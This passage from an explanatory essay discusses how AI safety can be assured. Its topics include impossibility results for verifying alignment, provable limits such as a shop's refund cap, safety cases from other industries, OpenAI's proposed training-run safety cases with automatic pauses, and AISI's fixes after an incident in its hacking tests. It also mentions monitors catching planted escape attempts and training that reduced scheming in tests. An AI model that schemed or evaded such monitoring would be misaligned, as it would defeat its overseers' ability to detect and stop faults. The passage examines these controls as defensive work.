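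Agarwal combines these results into a trilemma. A perfect checker would never approve a bad system, never reject a good one, and finish in a reasonable time. Agarwal argues that a checker that has to cover an unlimited range of inputs can do any two of these but not all three.

Part of the argument uses a toy system that answers "yes" to every number above some threshold between 0 and 1. The system counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. A system with a threshold of 0.04 is aligned and one with 0.06 is not, but they give different answers only for numbers between 0.04 and 0.06. A tester who never tries a number in that gap cannot tell them apart, and however many numbers she tries, gaps will remain.

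This part of the argument applies only to testers who see just inputs and outputs, because somebody with white-box access could read the threshold. White-box access helps much less with a large model, since no single number inside it indicates whether it is aligned, and large networks remain difficult to check. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) adds that such impossibility results describe the worst case and do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

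Gumbau Mezquita extends Rice's theorem to systems that rewrite themselves and shows that no general method can determine whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change. A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping each version fixed while people use it and checking every new version before release.

### Proofs of narrow properties

The shop can prove its claim about refunds in a few lines. Let $n$ be the number of refunds so far today and $S$ their total in dollars. The software pays an amount $a$ only if $a \le 50$ and $n < 200$. At the start of the day, $S$ and $n$ are both 0, so $S \le 50n$. If that is true before a payment, it is still true afterwards, because

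$$S + a \le 50n + 50 = 50(n+1)$$

Since $n$ never exceeds 200, $S$ never exceeds 10,000. The proof does not refer to the model, so it holds even though nobody understands the model.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* applies similar reasoning to agents' actions, with a computer checking the proofs. For each action, a certificate states what must be true beforehand and what will be true afterwards if it is. These proofs guarantee their conclusions only if their premises are true. In the paper's trials of a different kind of certificate, the premise held for some input lengths and not others, so the paper limits that certificate's use on short adversarial queries. The premises of the shop's proof are that the software counts correctly and that there is no other way to pay, and the shop has to support both with ordinary evidence.

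Researchers can prove some things about a neural network itself, but so far these proofs are limited. Agarwal trained a tiny network with 129 adjustable numbers and tried to prove that its output stayed above a set level for a square region of inputs. The method succeeded for areas of up to 49% of the square but failed at 64% and above. The network had scored only 95% on a grid of test points, so some of that failure may reflect real errors in the network rather than a weak method. Frontier models are far larger, and a proof that one "behaves well" would need a formula for good behavior, as precise as "stays above this level", which nobody has.

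Agarwal advises anyone making a safety claim to state what the guarantee covers, what falls outside it, and which of the three qualities they gave up. The shop's claim about refunds meets this standard, but a statement that a model is "broadly safe" does not.

### Assurance cases in other industries and for AI

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. British regulations have required them for offshore oil and gas installations since 1992, and companies also use them for cars, medical systems and high-rise buildings. Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and smaller claims and evidence below it. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases drawn in one widely used format.

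In these industries, engineers start the case when they start the design and update it until the system goes out of use. Aviation has similar rules for software. Kierans and colleagues describe a standard that requires companies to document their work throughout the software's life, so that regulators can trace and audit it.

Feakins and colleagues think that most work on safety cases for AI overlooks the decisions made during development. Researchers tend to write the case when a model is ready for release, and to argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft are safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash." In the paper's own example of a safety case, the developer has to show how it dealt with each danger during development, at release and afterwards.

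This is a fair criticism, but AI developers cannot simply copy aircraft makers. Engineers know from physics why a thicker part is less likely to break, whereas Anthropic learned which training data made Claude behave better mostly by trying many versions. An argument based on Anthropic's design decisions would therefore still rely heavily on tests.

OpenAI's proposals start earlier, during training. In September 2026, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new behaviour.

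According to a Chinese news article, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* by 卜, the case for a training run would cover the model's training, the sandbox and the monitoring. If staff did not respond to a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. OpenAI would also have a plan for pausing every affected run if somebody found a defeater, meaning a flaw that might invalidate the case, such as a new security hole. Planning this in advance is easier than deciding what to do when a pause has just become expensive.

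In October, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which sets out the practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need. AISI says that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices for managing its risks, and that dangers now appear while a model is still in development. The guidance therefore addresses gaps in how developers train and evaluate models, as Daws (2026) reports in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*. AISI hopes to work out the practices with developers and others rather than make them compulsory, and they could later become formal standards.

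AISI had already changed its own practices after the incident in its hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused the riskiest tests and made three changes before resuming most of its work:

- It tightened its controls on internet access.
- It began to monitor tests while they were running.
- It reviewed how it designs the tests and the environments in which agents work.

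These are sensible fixes for the weaknesses the incident revealed. For an assurance case, AISI would also need figures, such as the share of planted escape attempts its monitors catch and how quickly someone ends the run.

### Cases that developers write to persuade

A developer that wants to release a product has an incentive to write a safety case that makes the product look safe. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for documents that only confirm what the company had already decided. Kierans and colleagues cite Japan as a warning, because its nuclear power rules before the 2011 Fukushima disaster let serious problems persist despite formal compliance. Feakins and colleagues discuss the AI safety researcher Greenblatt, who worries that writing safety cases is bad for developers' thinking and would prefer that they focus on collecting evidence.

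OpenAI's guidelines are meant to deal with this inside the company. Under them, another member of staff would look for flaws in the case and write a dissenting report, and the training team would have to reply. Several senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. Auditors would get enough access to check whether the case holds up.

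A written dissent is valuable as a record. If a danger it warned about later caused harm, the company could not say that nobody had thought of it. But the dissenter and the people with vetoes would all work for OpenAI, and the vetoes would be useful only if those people were willing to use them.

Outsiders can reduce the problem further by producing some of the evidence themselves. Suppose an auditor plants the faults, chooses the night of the shutdown drill and times the response. The developer could still write a persuasive account of its monitoring, but it could not credibly claim a four-minute delay if the auditor had measured nine hours. The auditor would need far more access than the lowest audit level provides. She could also add defeaters that the developer had left out, which it would have to answer before release.

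Greenblatt's worry is reasonable if writing the case replaces looking for problems. The best answer is to accept no claim in the case until somebody has seriously tried to defeat it. A developer could also publish its failed drills along with the successful ones, since a record with no failures may only mean that the drills were too easy.

### How much control is adequate

Even an honest case leaves open how much control is enough. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, the first being that it does not define acceptable harms or risk thresholds. The committee thinks the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept.

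Some safety rules don't set a single threshold. In Britain, companies have to make many risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing them until doing more would take money and effort grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose the shop rarely makes more than 60 genuine refunds in a day. Cutting the daily limit from 200 to 100 would halve the worst loss and rarely delay a genuine refund, so the shop should do it. Cutting the limit to 10 would leave most honest customers waiting, so the shop could reasonably refuse.

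It is hard to see how the same principle helps with existential catastrophe, where the harm can seem infinite, though Feakins and colleagues suggest that it does. If the harm were infinite, no precaution would be disproportionate, and the principle would forbid any system with the slightest chance of causing it. To apply the principle, somebody would have to put a finite value on the disaster or set a maximum probability, and engineers cannot settle either by measuring the system.

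For more ordinary harm, a developer can work out a threshold from the damage it could repair. If an agent can cause a loss of up to $r$ dollars a second, and the developer needs $t$ seconds to notice and stop it, the loss is at most $rt$. Suppose an agent with no daily limit can pay out $50 a second, and its developer could repay $100,000. The developer then has to notice and stop a fault within 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. If its slowest drill took nine hours, its control is inadequate, because the agent could have paid out $1.62 million by then. People can agree on this even if they disagree about how safe AI should be in general.

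An agent with open access to the web has no known $r$, so its developer cannot calculate how quickly it needs to respond. The developer could restrict the agent's access until it can put a limit on the harm, or ask somebody else to accept the risk.

In safety engineering, a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept the risk that remains after every precaution. Feakins and colleagues suggest, for example, that a developer might accept the risk left by a training method that cut scheming from over 10% to under 1% in tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research. The shop's owner can accept the risk of losing $10,000 a day because it is her money. But if an agent might break into other people's computers, its developer would be accepting a risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it, so somebody who answers to them should decide.
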